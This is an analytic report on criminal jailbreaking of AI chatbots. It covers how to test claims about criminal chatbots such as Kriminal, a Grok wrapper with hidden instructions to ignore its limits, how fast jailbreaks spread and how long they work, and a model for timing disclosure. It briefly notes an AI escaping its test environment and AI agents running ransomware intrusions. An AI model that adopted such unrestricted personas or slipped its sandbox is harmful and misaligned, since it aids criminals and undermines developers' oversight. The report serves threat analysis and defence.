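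The evidence so far suggests that papers have contributed less to everyday criminal jailbreaking than public hobbyists have. This judgement is based on what is common on forums, so it may not apply to a small, skilled group that reads papers and keeps its results private. The risk also varies a good deal between papers. A prompt that anyone can paste into a popular model saves a criminal most of the work, but much of that work remains if the paper gives only a success rate and a general description of the weakness.

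## Testing whether a claimed weakness or tool is real

A jailbreak can spread across several forums without ever having worked, so an analyst has to decide how much of the claim to believe before asking how fast it spread. Five checks help: whether there is a demonstration, whether the output shown comes from the model named, whether anyone can repeat the result, whether the jailbreak unblocks anything harmful, and whether a weaker or free model could do the same. The easiest check comes first, and many claims fail before anyone has to pay a seller or run suspicious code.

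### The five checks

#### Is there a demonstration?

Some claims are only advertising. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes a service that its sellers market to criminals as an uncensored AI. Advertisements like this show what sellers think buyers want, and asking for a demonstration is a quick way to rule out unsupported claims.

Demonstrations are easy to fake. Anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking a screenshot, or crop out an earlier message in which they gave the model the answer to repeat. A missing demonstration doesn't prove that a claim is false, because a seller with a real jailbreak has a good reason to keep its text hidden.

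#### Does it come from the model named?

Which model a service runs on determines who can fix the problem. If it secretly runs on xAI's chatbot Grok, xAI can close the account and improve Grok's safeguards. But nobody can withdraw the copies of an open-weight model.

Investigators can try to identify the model behind a service by reading its code, watching which companies' servers it contacts, or training a classifier to recognise a model's answers, as the *Malla* study did. Asking the chatbot what it is is the least reliable method. The operator can tell it what to answer, and models sometimes name the wrong developer even without such instructions because they were trained partly on text from other chatbots. Even a correct identification can go out of date, since a seller can switch models overnight.

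#### Can anyone repeat it?

A model can answer the same request differently each time. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, a member who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, which is all he needs for a screenshot. Repeating the test shows whether the jailbreak works reliably or he was lucky.

Testers can also give up too early. If a jailbreak works one time in five, a tester who makes five attempts will see only refusals about a third of the time. Thirty refusals in a row would be much better evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work, because even a jailbreak that works one time in ten would fail that many times in a row only about 4% of the time.

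Jailbreaks for hosted models often last only a few days, so a test that fails a month later doesn't show that the original post was false. The tester should record the date, the model version and the number of attempts, including failed ones.

#### Does it unblock anything harmful?

A jailbreak may make a chatbot claim that it no longer follows any rules without changing the help it gives. Hughes and colleagues found that, in the chats crime forum members post to show off a chatbot without rules, the chatbot mostly discussed crime in very general terms. A simple test is to send the model the same request without the jailbreak. If the answer is just as good, the jailbreak didn't unblock anything.

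The answer also has to be correct. Code can look like malware but fail to run, and checking it safely takes expertise and an isolated computer. Testing with only a mild request can make a dangerous jailbreak look trivial, and one alarming answer can make a narrow jailbreak look universal. These judgements can have large consequences. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 after discovering a jailbreak for it.

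#### Could a weaker or free model do the same?

A jailbreak adds little to what criminals can already do if a model that anyone can download gives the same help. ThreatDown, a security company, counted 22 million downloads in 30 days for Hugging Face models with labels such as "uncensored", although one person can account for many downloads.

A tester has to give every model the same task for the comparison to be fair. The security company Forescout did this by asking 50 commercial, open-source and underground models to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. The underground models did better than the open-source ones at the basic vulnerability tasks but worse than the commercial ones. Across all the models, failure rates ranged from 48% on the first vulnerability task to 93% on the harder exploit task.

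These results soon went out of date. In a later round, Forescout found that every model it tested completed both vulnerability tasks, and half wrote a simple exploit without help. According to Kommersant, the December 2026 study by Positive Technologies and ITMO puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks at 5 to 13 months. So even if no free model can match a jailbreak's output today, one may well do so within about a year.

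A product can still be harmful when a free equivalent exists, because a beginner who can't install a model at home may be able to log in to a website.

### What the checks show about criminal chatbots

ThreatDown concludes that most criminal AI products are wrappers around jailbroken models, resold access to a legitimate service, or frauds whose sellers take the money and disappear. It calls models that criminals have trained from scratch "vanishingly rare".

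The name WormGPT no longer refers to a single product. Rapid7 reports that the original's creator shut it down in August 2023 and that the modern versions share no code with it. Some are wrappers around models such as Grok or Mixtral. A buyer's complaint about one WormGPT is therefore poor evidence about another, and an analyst who counts mentions of the name may be counting several unrelated services.

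#### The developers' admission

The purported developers who admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT could match their criminal chatbot also described the chatbot as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues quote their post, which dates from the second quarter of 2024.

The same post says the chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from 2021. If so, the product wasn't ChatGPT, and the developers were using that name loosely for any capable chatbot. GPT-J was also far weaker than the ChatGPT of 2024. The product failed the last check by its makers' own description, because anyone could have downloaded the same model for free.

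Nobody has confirmed that the posters were the developers, but they named a specific public model, which readers could run and compare with the product. That makes the admission easier to test than the usual claim about a secret model.

#### The leaked source code

Positive Technologies and ITMO had better evidence about another service because its source code had leaked. Kommersant reports that more than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. The service ran on an open Mistral model, which based its answers on publicly available cybersecurity articles. The service gave the model hidden instructions to act as an AI without restrictions.

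The seller had advertised automatic port scanning (checking a computer for open network connections) and viruses that change their own code. Neither function existed, and the service only paraphrased public material.

A tester who only chats with a service can report that a function didn't work, but can't tell whether it was missing, broken or reserved for customers on a more expensive plan. Leaked source code can settle this if it is complete and recent, but only for that one service.

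The business may still have been profitable. Services of this kind cost $60 to $700, according to the study. If each of the 200 customers made one payment in that range, the seller took in $12,000 to $140,000.

#### Kriminal

Kriminal is a subscription service on the ordinary web that starts at $12.99 a month. Its operators advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets one program use another company's service), but ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that it was a jailbreak wrapped around Grok. The code the site sends to visitors' browsers named Grok as the main engine for its chats. When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona and identify its model, it answered Grok 4. It also revealed hidden instructions for the underlying model to ignore its limits.

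SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes this finding as well supported because two methods led to the same company. The evidence that Kriminal also used Anthropic's Claude is weaker. Claude appears in the code, but the chatbot's answers didn't confirm that the service used it, and the code doesn't show how the operators got access to it.

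The evidence that Kriminal ran on Grok also has gaps. The code lists versions of Grok 3, but the chatbot's output named Grok 4. The operators may have upgraded without changing the label, or the chatbot may have given the wrong version. The two methods also aren't fully independent, since the operators wrote both the code and the chatbot's instructions. But they had little reason to plant evidence that contradicted their own advertising, so Kriminal probably did run on Grok. ThreatDown doesn't report whether the service's code mode produced working malware.

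Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages. Even if these unverified figures are right, they come to about eight messages per user. The cheapest paid plan allows around 200 messages a month, so most of the users probably only tried the free version.

#### Luciferus

Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* reviews Luciferus, an uncensored service that a seller advertised on a hacking forum in August 2026. According to Markovic, the seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Sophos couldn't verify this, but thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

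Sophos then asked the cheapest version for a simple program that would let an attacker control someone else's computer. The service supplied code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test shows only that Luciferus will answer a direct request for malware. Simple programs of this type have been public for years, and a free uncensored model could probably have written one.

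Sophos still concludes that developments like this give less skilled criminals abilities that only experienced developers used to have. That may be true of the wider market, but one untested program is weak evidence for it.

The prices also didn't match. The forum post offered three plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website listed plans with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. This doesn't prove fraud, but a buyer could have noticed it in a few minutes and asked the seller about it.

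#### A product that partly worked

Some products do more. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo examined the criminal AI platform Xanthorox and found that it could generate malicious code that criminals could use on its own or build into something more damaging. Rapid7 is more cautious, treating Xanthorox as an ambitiously marketed product whose broader claims nobody has fully verified. Both assessments can be right, since a platform may write usable code and still lack much of what its seller promises.

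### Why false claims are so common

Sellers exaggerate because AI attracts attention. Sophos saw sellers relabel established attack tools as "AI-enabled" after connecting them to a mainstream model, which mainly made the tools more convenient. Members who aren't selling anything may exaggerate to look skilled. In April 2026, the administrator of one forum presented a tool for hiding malware in almost the same words as a post on X from the day before. He said he had used an AI coding assistant to refine the tool. The tool may well have been real, but the copied text makes it hard to tell what he had contributed.

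Fraud is common because the buyer of an illegal product can't complain to the police. Rapid7 describes "scam-of-the-month" services on Telegram that charge a few dozen dollars for entry, and says that sellers use new brand names to rebuild credibility after a service fails. Even criminals who work together cheat one another. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an affiliate of The Gentlemen, a group that develops ransomware (software that locks victims' files until they pay). Affiliates carry out the attacks and share the proceeds with the group. This one ran a parallel website for leaking stolen data while extorting about two dozen victims, to keep the money for himself.

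#### How members check one another

Forum members mostly judge the person making the claim. They look at how long the account has existed, how others have reacted to its posts, and whether anyone has filed a complaint in the forum's arbitration section. One seller in the Sophos review had written more than 400 posts over four years and received over 600 positive reactions. He was launching a marketplace that supposedly used machine learning to sort stolen company data. His record is decent evidence that he wouldn't vanish with the money, but little evidence of whether the sorting worked.

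These signals can also fail. Sophos saw two new accounts advertise access to AI models and quickly win endorsements, some of which may have come from the sellers' friends or second accounts. Another seller had drawn several complaints but kept trading because the forum appeared to have resolved them all. An administrator's rank makes his posts more credible even when he has copied them.

Technical criticism is more useful when members bother to give it. The member whose antivirus tutorial others mocked had written only that his method "should" work, and the post as Hughes and colleagues quote it contains no test result. Some members admit that they are unsure. In late 2025, one said he didn't know how well his AI-assisted attack would work in practice and was hesitant to use it.

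### When disbelief is the mistake

An analyst should judge a claimed weakness separately from the product being sold. After reading many false advertisements, an analyst may start to dismiss new ones unread, which would have been a mistake with Kriminal. Its operators apparently lied about having their own model, but the lie concealed a fact xAI needed to know, that someone was reselling Grok with instructions meant to defeat its safeguards.

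Rapid7 also warns against dismissing the short-lived brands outright, because some provide uncensored answers. A bad product can improve quickly because a seller who already has customers and a payment page can switch to a better model without building anything new.

A lack of forum posts about a capability can mislead researchers as much as boasting can. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the people who use AI most effectively may have little incentive to post their results. The forums they studied held no credible account of AI finding a new vulnerability. According to ThreatDown, however, Google identified in May 2026 what it believed was the first exploit that criminals had developed with AI for a flaw unknown to defenders. Google disrupted the campaign before the criminals could use the exploit widely.

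Leaks sometimes show what skilled groups say in private. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) analyses the group's internal chats from November 2025 to April 2026, including discussion of its use of AI. KELA attributes about 10% of the year's ransomware victims to The Gentlemen. Outsiders learned of the chats when someone advertised them on several forums in early May. An analyst searching those forums the previous winter would probably have found little of this information.

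### A scale of confidence

Analysts can record how far the evidence for a claim has got:

| Level | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | A post or advertisement | MessiahGPT, going by its marketing |
| Demonstrated | An outsider has seen the output | Luciferus, which produced code that nobody ran |
| Traced | More than one kind of evidence identifies the model | Kriminal's use of Grok |
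| Confirmed | Independent testers repeat the result, and the harmful output works | A developer reproduces a jailbreak that a researcher reported |
| Seen in an attack | A victim's or attacker's records show its use | A jailbreak in the chat logs of a ransomware attacker |

The scale leaves out whether a free model could do the same, because that affects how much a weakness matters, not whether it is real.

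Evidence for the highest level has become easier to find because attackers have left their own records exposed. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an AI-driven operation run by affiliates of two ransomware groups. The company found seven exposed servers, and Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) reports that they also held stolen credentials and 46 versions of the file-locking software. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), the affiliates approved the AI's steps and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Some of these attacks may have failed.

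The security company CloudSEK found a similar directory belonging to an affiliate of another ransomware group, Aurora. It contained his command history, and Cyber Security News reports that it also held his chats with an AI coding assistant. He had gained extensive access to 17 targets. An investigator can compare the two records to check whether the attacker used what the AI suggested, which a forum post can almost never show. But these cases come from people careless enough to leave a server open, so they may not represent more disciplined attackers.

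An attack that involved AI may not have involved a jailbreak, since the assistant may have done only ordinary programming. Positive Technologies and ITMO reviewed 55 documented cases, and only five described AI acting autonomously or nearly so. Kommersant notes that these five included lawful searches for vulnerabilities and tests in which an AI escaped its isolated environment. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI running in a loop. To place a particular jailbreak at the top of the scale, an investigator would have to find it in the attacker's records and show that the model's answer contributed to the attack.

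## Measuring how fast knowledge spreads and how long it stays useful

Even a confirmed jailbreak is of little use to a criminal who learns of it after the developer has fixed it. To judge how much a forum gained from a weakness, an analyst needs to know when members learned of it and when it stopped working.

Spread lag is the time between a starting event, such as a model's release, and the weakness's appearance in a criminal community. Useful life is the time during which a shared jailbreak still works. Between them they cover four intervals:

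| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Release to first claim | A developer releases a model | A forum member claims to have bypassed its safeguards |
| Publication to first mention | Someone publishes a method | A forum member posts the method or a link to it |
| First mention to sale | A forum member first posts the method | Someone pays for a product that uses it |
| Sharing to failure | A member shares a jailbreak | The jailbreak no longer works |

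### What the first known post can show

A post from 10 May shows that at least one member had the idea by then. Someone may have shared it earlier on a forum the analyst doesn't collect from, or in a post that a moderator later deleted. The community therefore first learned of the idea no later than the date of the earliest known post, and the true spread lag is at most the lag calculated from that date.

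A jailbreak can circulate for months before it appears where researchers are looking. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. These were mostly hobbyist communities, but they left better records than crime forums do. Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later, so anyone watching only the websites would usually have dated them too late. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

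False claims cause the opposite error. A member can announce a jailbreak he doesn't have, so the first claim may come well before anyone has a working method. Analysts should record the date of the first claim and the date of the first working method separately.

The start and end of a jailbreak's useful life are both uncertain. Suppose a member shares a jailbreak on 1 May, a second member reports on 4 May that it works, and a third reports on 9 May that it no longer does. If both reports are right, the jailbreak lasted between three and eight days after it was shared. But the person who wrote it may have been using it since March, and the third member may have tried it on a different version of the model.

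#### Why the known cases tend to be fast

A jailbreak that appears a day after a model's release is usually more newsworthy than one that appears seven months later. Even if both were equally likely to be covered, reports written soon after a release would contain mostly short lags between release and jailbreak, because the long ones haven't happened yet.

In a hypothetical example, researchers publish 20 papers on the same day, and forum members post links to four of them, after 5, 20, 60 and 200 days. An analyst who checks the forum after a month finds two links, with an average lag of about 12 days. After a year, the same analyst would find all four, with an average lag of 71 days. Neither average includes the 16 papers that nobody shared.

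A better measure is the share of all the papers that reached a forum within a fixed time, which in this example is 10% within 30 days. To calculate it, researchers have to choose the papers in advance and keep checking the forums for all of them. None of the studies of AI on crime forums has done this, so the real cases below show how fast knowledge can spread but give little evidence of how fast it usually does.

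### From a model's release to the first claim

In the fastest well-dated case, a claimed jailbreak appeared about one day after the model's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 10 June, a Russian-speaking member of a dark web forum claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and used its blind spots to get round restrictions on information security topics. The threat-intelligence company ZeroFox recorded the claim in its *Flash Report*, which covers jailbreak discussions up to 16 June. The member posted a demonstration and his complete jailbreak, but ZeroFox doesn't report testing it and notes that it can't always verify its information independently.

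ZeroFox stopped collecting data a week after the release, so it would have missed any later claim. The data is good evidence that one forum member made a claim quickly, but it can't show whether other forums took a week or three months.

A claim this fast doesn't have to involve much new work. On 8 June, the day before the release, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including two older versions of Claude. Someone with that many jailbreaks can try them all on a new model within hours, and a dishonest seller can just add the new model's name to the advertisement.

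Old jailbreaks sometimes work on new models. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers who report AI weaknesses, tests its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on the day it came out. The lag between a model's release and a working jailbreak can therefore be close to zero. This makes the forum member's claim more plausible, though his method may have been unrelated to those 11.

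He may also have copied someone. Hall mentions a public jailbreak for Fable 5 that went viral before Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, but doesn't give its exact date, so it is unclear which came first.

ZeroFox found no offers of a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram. This is only weak evidence that sellers were slow, because the model would not have been available to their customers after 12 June.

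#### The slower start in 2023

Crime forums seem to have taken much longer to respond to ChatGPT. In the CrimeBB data, Hughes and colleagues found that threads about jailbreaks and WormGPT increased a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Threads about reselling OpenAI credit increased after a similar delay.

The lag did not necessarily shrink from months to a day, because the two figures are based on different events, a single post and a visible increase in discussion. The topic model could also have missed a few early threads. Hobbyists were certainly faster than the forum data suggest. Shen and colleagues dated the first jailbreak in the earliest large family to 8 January 2023, 39 days after ChatGPT's release.

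Crime forums have probably become faster since then, because members now have a stock of old methods and know to try them on each new model. To measure the change, someone would have to compare when the first claims against ChatGPT and Fable 5 appeared, but nobody has established the date for ChatGPT.

### From publication to the first forum mention

On 9 July 2025, a member of a vetted forum linked to *InfoFlood* (2025), a paper describing an automated way to reword forbidden requests so that safeguards fail to recognise them. In tests on four widely used models, the method succeeded up to three times as often as earlier attacks. The researchers had submitted the paper to a preprint server 26 days earlier, on 13 June.

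Twenty-six days is the longest the lag for this post could have been. The submission arrived late on a Friday, and the server normally releases such papers the following Monday evening, US time. Most readers could therefore have first seen it on 16 or 17 June, which shortens the lag to 22 or 23 days. The member may also have posted the link before 9 July, because Dupont and colleagues dated threads by when Flare's software first found them. Someone may have shared the paper earlier on another forum.

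News coverage suggests a much shorter lag. 404 Media described the paper for general readers in *Researchers Jailbreak AI by Flooding It With Bullshit Jargon*. The article was out by the morning of 8 July, when a message-board user, highplainsdem (2025), reposted the start of it. If the forum member learned of the paper from this coverage, he may have shared it within a day or two of the article appearing.

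He linked to the paper, not the article, but he could have found the paper through the article. The altered usernames in the study also suggest that he had answered a question about news coverage of a criminal chatbot in January, so he probably followed news about AI. This evidence is circumstantial, and he may have found the paper on his own.

If forum members find papers by browsing preprints, a paper could reach a forum at any time after it goes online. If they mostly react to the news, an obscure paper might never get there, while one with press coverage on its first day could arrive almost immediately. An analyst should therefore record the date of the first news story as well as the date of publication. Dupont and colleagues mention other posts that shared academic papers but don't give their dates, so this one case can't establish a typical lag.

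### From first mention to sale

The best-dated example is Trim, the forum member who posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude and later announced an automated scanning service. Antipov dates the guide to 13 March 2026 and the announcement to 21 June, 100 days later. Mascellino gives a later date for the guide, which would shorten the gap to 82 days.

However, Trim was still looking for testers and business partners on 21 June, so his first sale, if he ever made one, probably came more than 100 days after his first post.

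Trim put at least one part of the product together much faster. According to Antipov, Trim said he had adapted the product's hidden instructions from Fable 5's leaked system prompt. Unless the prompt leaked before the model's release on 9 June, Trim obtained it, adapted it and announced the result within 12 days. The forum member's claim of 10 June also involved Fable 5's system prompt, but nothing shows that Trim got the prompt from that member.

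Difficulty getting the materials doesn't explain the delay either. Trim said he had bought access to Claude from an unofficial reseller for $4, and the product's 14 conventional scanning tools already existed. He presumably spent much of the time making the parts work together, though he may also have been busy with something else.

In the *Malla* study, the first criminal listing appeared in 2023, 133 days after ChatGPT's release and 44 days after the earliest dated public project. These dates suggest that a market can form within a few months of a new kind of model becoming available. The 44-day gap doesn't measure how long anyone took to turn a particular jailbreak into a service, because the project and the listing were different products.

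### How long a shared jailbreak works

#### In 2023, often for months

Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from the 11 largest families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time. They asked 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade and counted how often the model gave a real answer:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Without a jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
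|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

Jailbreaks that existed in March still worked on the version released 104 days later, but most had stopped working by the November version, released 250 days after the first version. An early jailbreak on this model therefore typically stayed useful for between about three and a half and eight months.

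The figures without a jailbreak are high because some questions asked for legal and financial advice, which the model often gave. By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with an average jailbreak added than one asked directly. It even refused simple arithmetic when the prompt included a jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves.

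They also found that one of the most effective jailbreaks had been online for more than 240 days. This measures only how long it was available, since a web page can stay up long after the jailbreak on it has stopped working.

#### Since late 2024, usually for days

Since late 2024, the few working jailbreaks for mainstream models on the crime forums have usually lasted only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues base this finding on what members said, whereas Shen and colleagues ran tests, so their findings aren't directly comparable. But a drop from months to days is too large for the difference in method to fully explain.

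One likely reason is that developers can now respond without retraining the whole model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals can be months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate safety classifier is much easier to update.

They tested this idea on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. A classifier trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In a comparison that allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary requests, retraining the classifier weekly cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. People labelled only the first month's examples, and later retraining used the classifier's own labels.

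This worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually. A classifier that learns from its own labels could miss a completely new kind of jailbreak, label it harmless, and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to fool the classifier, which is optimistic for people who trade jailbreaks. They showed that weekly updates can work against well-known methods, but they didn't examine what AI companies do.

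#### Why the jailbreaks on forums may not be typical

The figure of a few days is for jailbreaks that members shared. These may fail soonest, because wide sharing gives a developer more chances to notice them. When Shen and colleagues tested 129 jailbreaks from smaller families, most had failed by November 2023, but three still worked more than 80% of the time. Two of those three came from Discord, where some groups were invitation-only.

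Shared jailbreaks could also look short-lived because of when members post them. Hughes and colleagues note that developers of criminal scripts and methods often sell them first and give them away once they become less effective. If members treat jailbreaks the same way, a jailbreak may be close to failing by the time someone posts it for free. A jailbreak that worked privately for three months and then failed four days after its author posted it would appear on the forum to have lasted four days.

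Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for AI services that produce sexual images of real people without consent, because a rising price could mean that safeguards were making the images harder to produce. Competition and demand also affect prices, so a price change alone would not show whether safeguards were working.

#### The wording and the general method

A developer can block one version of a jailbreak while the general method still works. After the November 2023 update, Shen and colleagues reworded the best jailbreak and raised its success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, usually within a few attempts. Larger families of jailbreaks stayed in circulation for an average of 208 days, compared with 42 days for small ones.

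This may explain how Trim could build a product on methods he had published 100 days earlier, even though most shared jailbreaks were failing within a week. He may have kept the general methods and changed the wording. The product may also have needed little jailbreaking, because many requests to check a website for security faults are legitimate. No account of his case includes a test of whether the original versions still worked in June.

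An analyst who records that "the role-play jailbreak" lasted a week should say whether that means one prompt or the whole approach. The distinction hardly matters for a downloaded open-weight model, because the original prompt stays useful as long as people want to use that copy.

#### Old jailbreaks on new models

0DIN's tests show how many known jailbreaks carry over from one model to the next. According to Hall, 130 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 worked on Opus 4.8 (30% fewer), and 11 worked on Fable 5 (88% fewer than on Opus 4.8).

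The last count is a minimum, because testing ended early when Fable 5 was suspended. But a complete test would have had to find more than eight times as many working jailbreaks to match the count for Opus 4.8, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue was, how it changed between tests, or how 0DIN decided that a jailbreak had worked.

0DIN runs a bounty business and sells tools for testing AI systems, so it benefits when customers believe every model has weaknesses. The falling counts do little to serve that interest, which makes them somewhat more credible than Hall's prediction that the figure for Fable 5 would rise.

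The bigger problem is that the catalogue may not resemble the collection of jailbreaks criminals have. 0DIN rewards researchers for disclosing jailbreaks responsibly, so developers have probably seen many of the entries and trained their models against them. Jailbreaks that only criminals know about may more often keep working after a new model is released.

### The known intervals

The confidence levels below apply to the length of each interval in the case described. No row gives a reliable average for all weaknesses.

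| Interval | Case | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to first claim | Fable 5, 2026 (ZeroFox) | About 1 day | High for the date of the post, low for whether the jailbreak worked |
| Release to a working older jailbreak | Fable 5, 2026 (Hall) | Same day | Medium, because only 0DIN reported the test |
| Release to a visible rise in jailbreak threads | ChatGPT, 2022–23 (Hughes and colleagues) | A few months | Medium, because small early discussions may be missing |
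| Publication to forum mention | *InfoFlood*, 2025 | At most 26 days | High as a maximum for this post |
| First mention to product announcement | Trim, 2026 (Antipov) | 100 days | Medium, because another account's dates give 82 |
| First mention to sale | Trim, 2026 | Unknown | None, because no account identifies a buyer |
| Sharing to failure | Early jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, 2023 (Shen and colleagues) | About 3½ to 8 months | Medium, because the tests covered only three versions |
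| Sharing to failure | Mainstream models since late 2024 (Hughes and colleagues) | A few days to a week | Medium, because it rests on members' accounts |

### Why fast claims and slow adoption are both real

Members of a criminal forum can learn of a jailbreak within a day and still take years to make much use of AI. They can hear about a weakness from a single post. To use it, they need a task where the model helps more than what they already have. To make money from it, they need customers or victims, and a way to collect payment without getting caught.

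Hughes and colleagues describe this process with a model from earlier research on cybercrime. In this model, a new criminal technique is possible only under the right conditions, and people have to overcome barriers to starting. They then look for ways to grow, run into bottlenecks, and depend on defenders being absent or ineffective. Eventually, competition for victims or customers limits growth. A published jailbreak mainly lowers a barrier to starting. A fraudster who uses one to write phishing emails still has to get them past spam filters and move the stolen money.

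Claude's spread through the underground shows that adoption can depend very little on jailbreaks. Members were already discussing Claude in 2023, but they adopted it en masse only after the updated versions of early 2026, and they used it mostly for ordinary programming that needs no jailbreak. The improved product seems to have mattered more than anything they had learned about its weaknesses.

Evidence of serious misuse also comes later than forum claims. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026, and all involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable 5, although a forum member had claimed to have bypassed its restrictions by 10 June. The suspension limited what anyone could do with the model that month. Fable 5 may still have been misused without appearing in the report, because Anthropic published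 only selected cases and investigators need time to find and understand an operation.

Making money is slower still. In the leaked criminal service that Kommersant describes, only about one in twenty registered users paid. Hughes and colleagues also found members in 2026 who were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

The short useful life of jailbreaks adds to the difficulty. If a product takes 100 days to build and each jailbreak lasts a week, the developer has to replace the jailbreak about 14 times before launch and keep replacing it afterwards. Someone with the skill to do that could have a business, since customers would pay to avoid the work. A jailbreak that a member saves from a forum will probably no longer work a month later.

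This protection is much weaker against someone who needs the model's help only once. A fraud operation that sends emails every day needs a working jailbreak to keep writing them, but a person who wanted one piece of harmful information still has the answer after the jailbreak fails. For that kind of misuse, a jailbreak that lasts two days may be as useful as one that lasts a year, and the one-day lag matters more than the slow growth of criminal businesses.

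## Choosing when to disclose

A researcher who finds a new jailbreak can usually tell the developer the same day. Deciding when to tell everyone else is harder. Publishing before there is a fix lets criminals read about the jailbreak, but if the researcher waits, criminals may find it themselves and use it while the public knows nothing about it.

### A simple timing model

Let T be the number of days until the developer fixes the weakness. Let λ (lambda) be the daily chance of rediscovery, meaning that a criminal independently finds the weakness while the researcher is keeping it private. Assume that this chance is the same every day, that nobody leaks the secret, and that criminals start exploiting the weakness as soon as they find it.

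The chance that no criminal has found the jailbreak by day t is e^(−λt), so the chance that at least one has is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over the whole period from day 0 to day T (in calculus, integrating it) gives the expected days of criminal use before the fix:

T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

The part after the minus sign is the average number of days the secret survives, so the formula subtracts these safe days from the total wait.

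Suppose the fix takes 30 days. If λ is 0.01, meaning criminals have about a 1% chance of finding the jailbreak each day, it stays secret for 26 days on average and criminals can use it for about 4. If λ is 0.05, it stays secret for between 15 and 16 days on average and criminals can use it for about 14. These averages combine very different outcomes. At 1% a day, there is a 74% chance that criminals find nothing before the fix, but if they find the jailbreak, they can use it for about 16 days on average.

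Now suppose the researcher publishes everything on day 0, criminals notice three days later, and the publicity makes the developer hurry. The three days are an assumption, because the measured lags vary too much to give a typical figure. Criminals can use the weakness for about 4 days if the developer fixes it on day 7, or about 7 days if the fix comes on day 10.

| What happens | Days of use if λ = 0.01 | Days of use if λ = 0.05 |
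|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays silent, fix on day 30 | 4 | 14 |
| Immediate publication, fix on day 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Immediate publication, fix on day 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Everyone stays silent, fix on day 10 | 0.5 | 2 |

When λ is 5% a day, publishing is clearly better than waiting silently for 30 days. When λ is 1% a day, publishing is only as good as waiting if the fix arrives on day 7, and worse if it arrives on day 10. With a day-10 fix, publishing becomes the better choice once λ reaches just under 2% a day.

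The last row matters most. In this model, publication helps only because it makes the developer act faster, so there is no reason to publish early if the developer would act just as fast on a private report. Before using publicity as pressure, a researcher should find out how long the developer usually takes to act on private reports.

Halving the wait for a fix also cuts expected criminal use by more than half. If criminals have a 1% chance of finding the jailbreak each day, shortening the wait from 30 days to 15 reduces expected use from 4 days to 1, because they have fewer days to find the jailbreak and fewer days to use it afterwards.

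#### What the model leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is the number of users. Suppose rediscovery gives the jailbreak to one group of five people, while publication gives it to 500. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a day, waiting silently for 30 days leads to about 70 person-days of criminal use, while publishing, with a fix on day 7, leads to 2,000. Counting users therefore reverses the result and favors waiting, unless the group of five posts the jailbreak on a forum.

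Severity is missing too. A more severe weakness makes each day of criminal use more harmful under every option, so severity alone doesn't change which option gives criminals the fewest days of use. It does matter when a hurried fix has drawbacks. A developer might accept a crude filter that annoys thousands of honest users to stop a model from helping with serious attacks, but not to stop it from writing rude poems.

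In the model, a fix also blocks every attempt. If a new filter blocks only 90% of them, a patient criminal can keep trying. For a criminal who needs only one harmful answer, the chance of finding the jailbreak at all before day 30 is a better measure than the number of days. That chance is 26% if the daily chance of finding it is 1%, and 78% if the daily chance is 5%.

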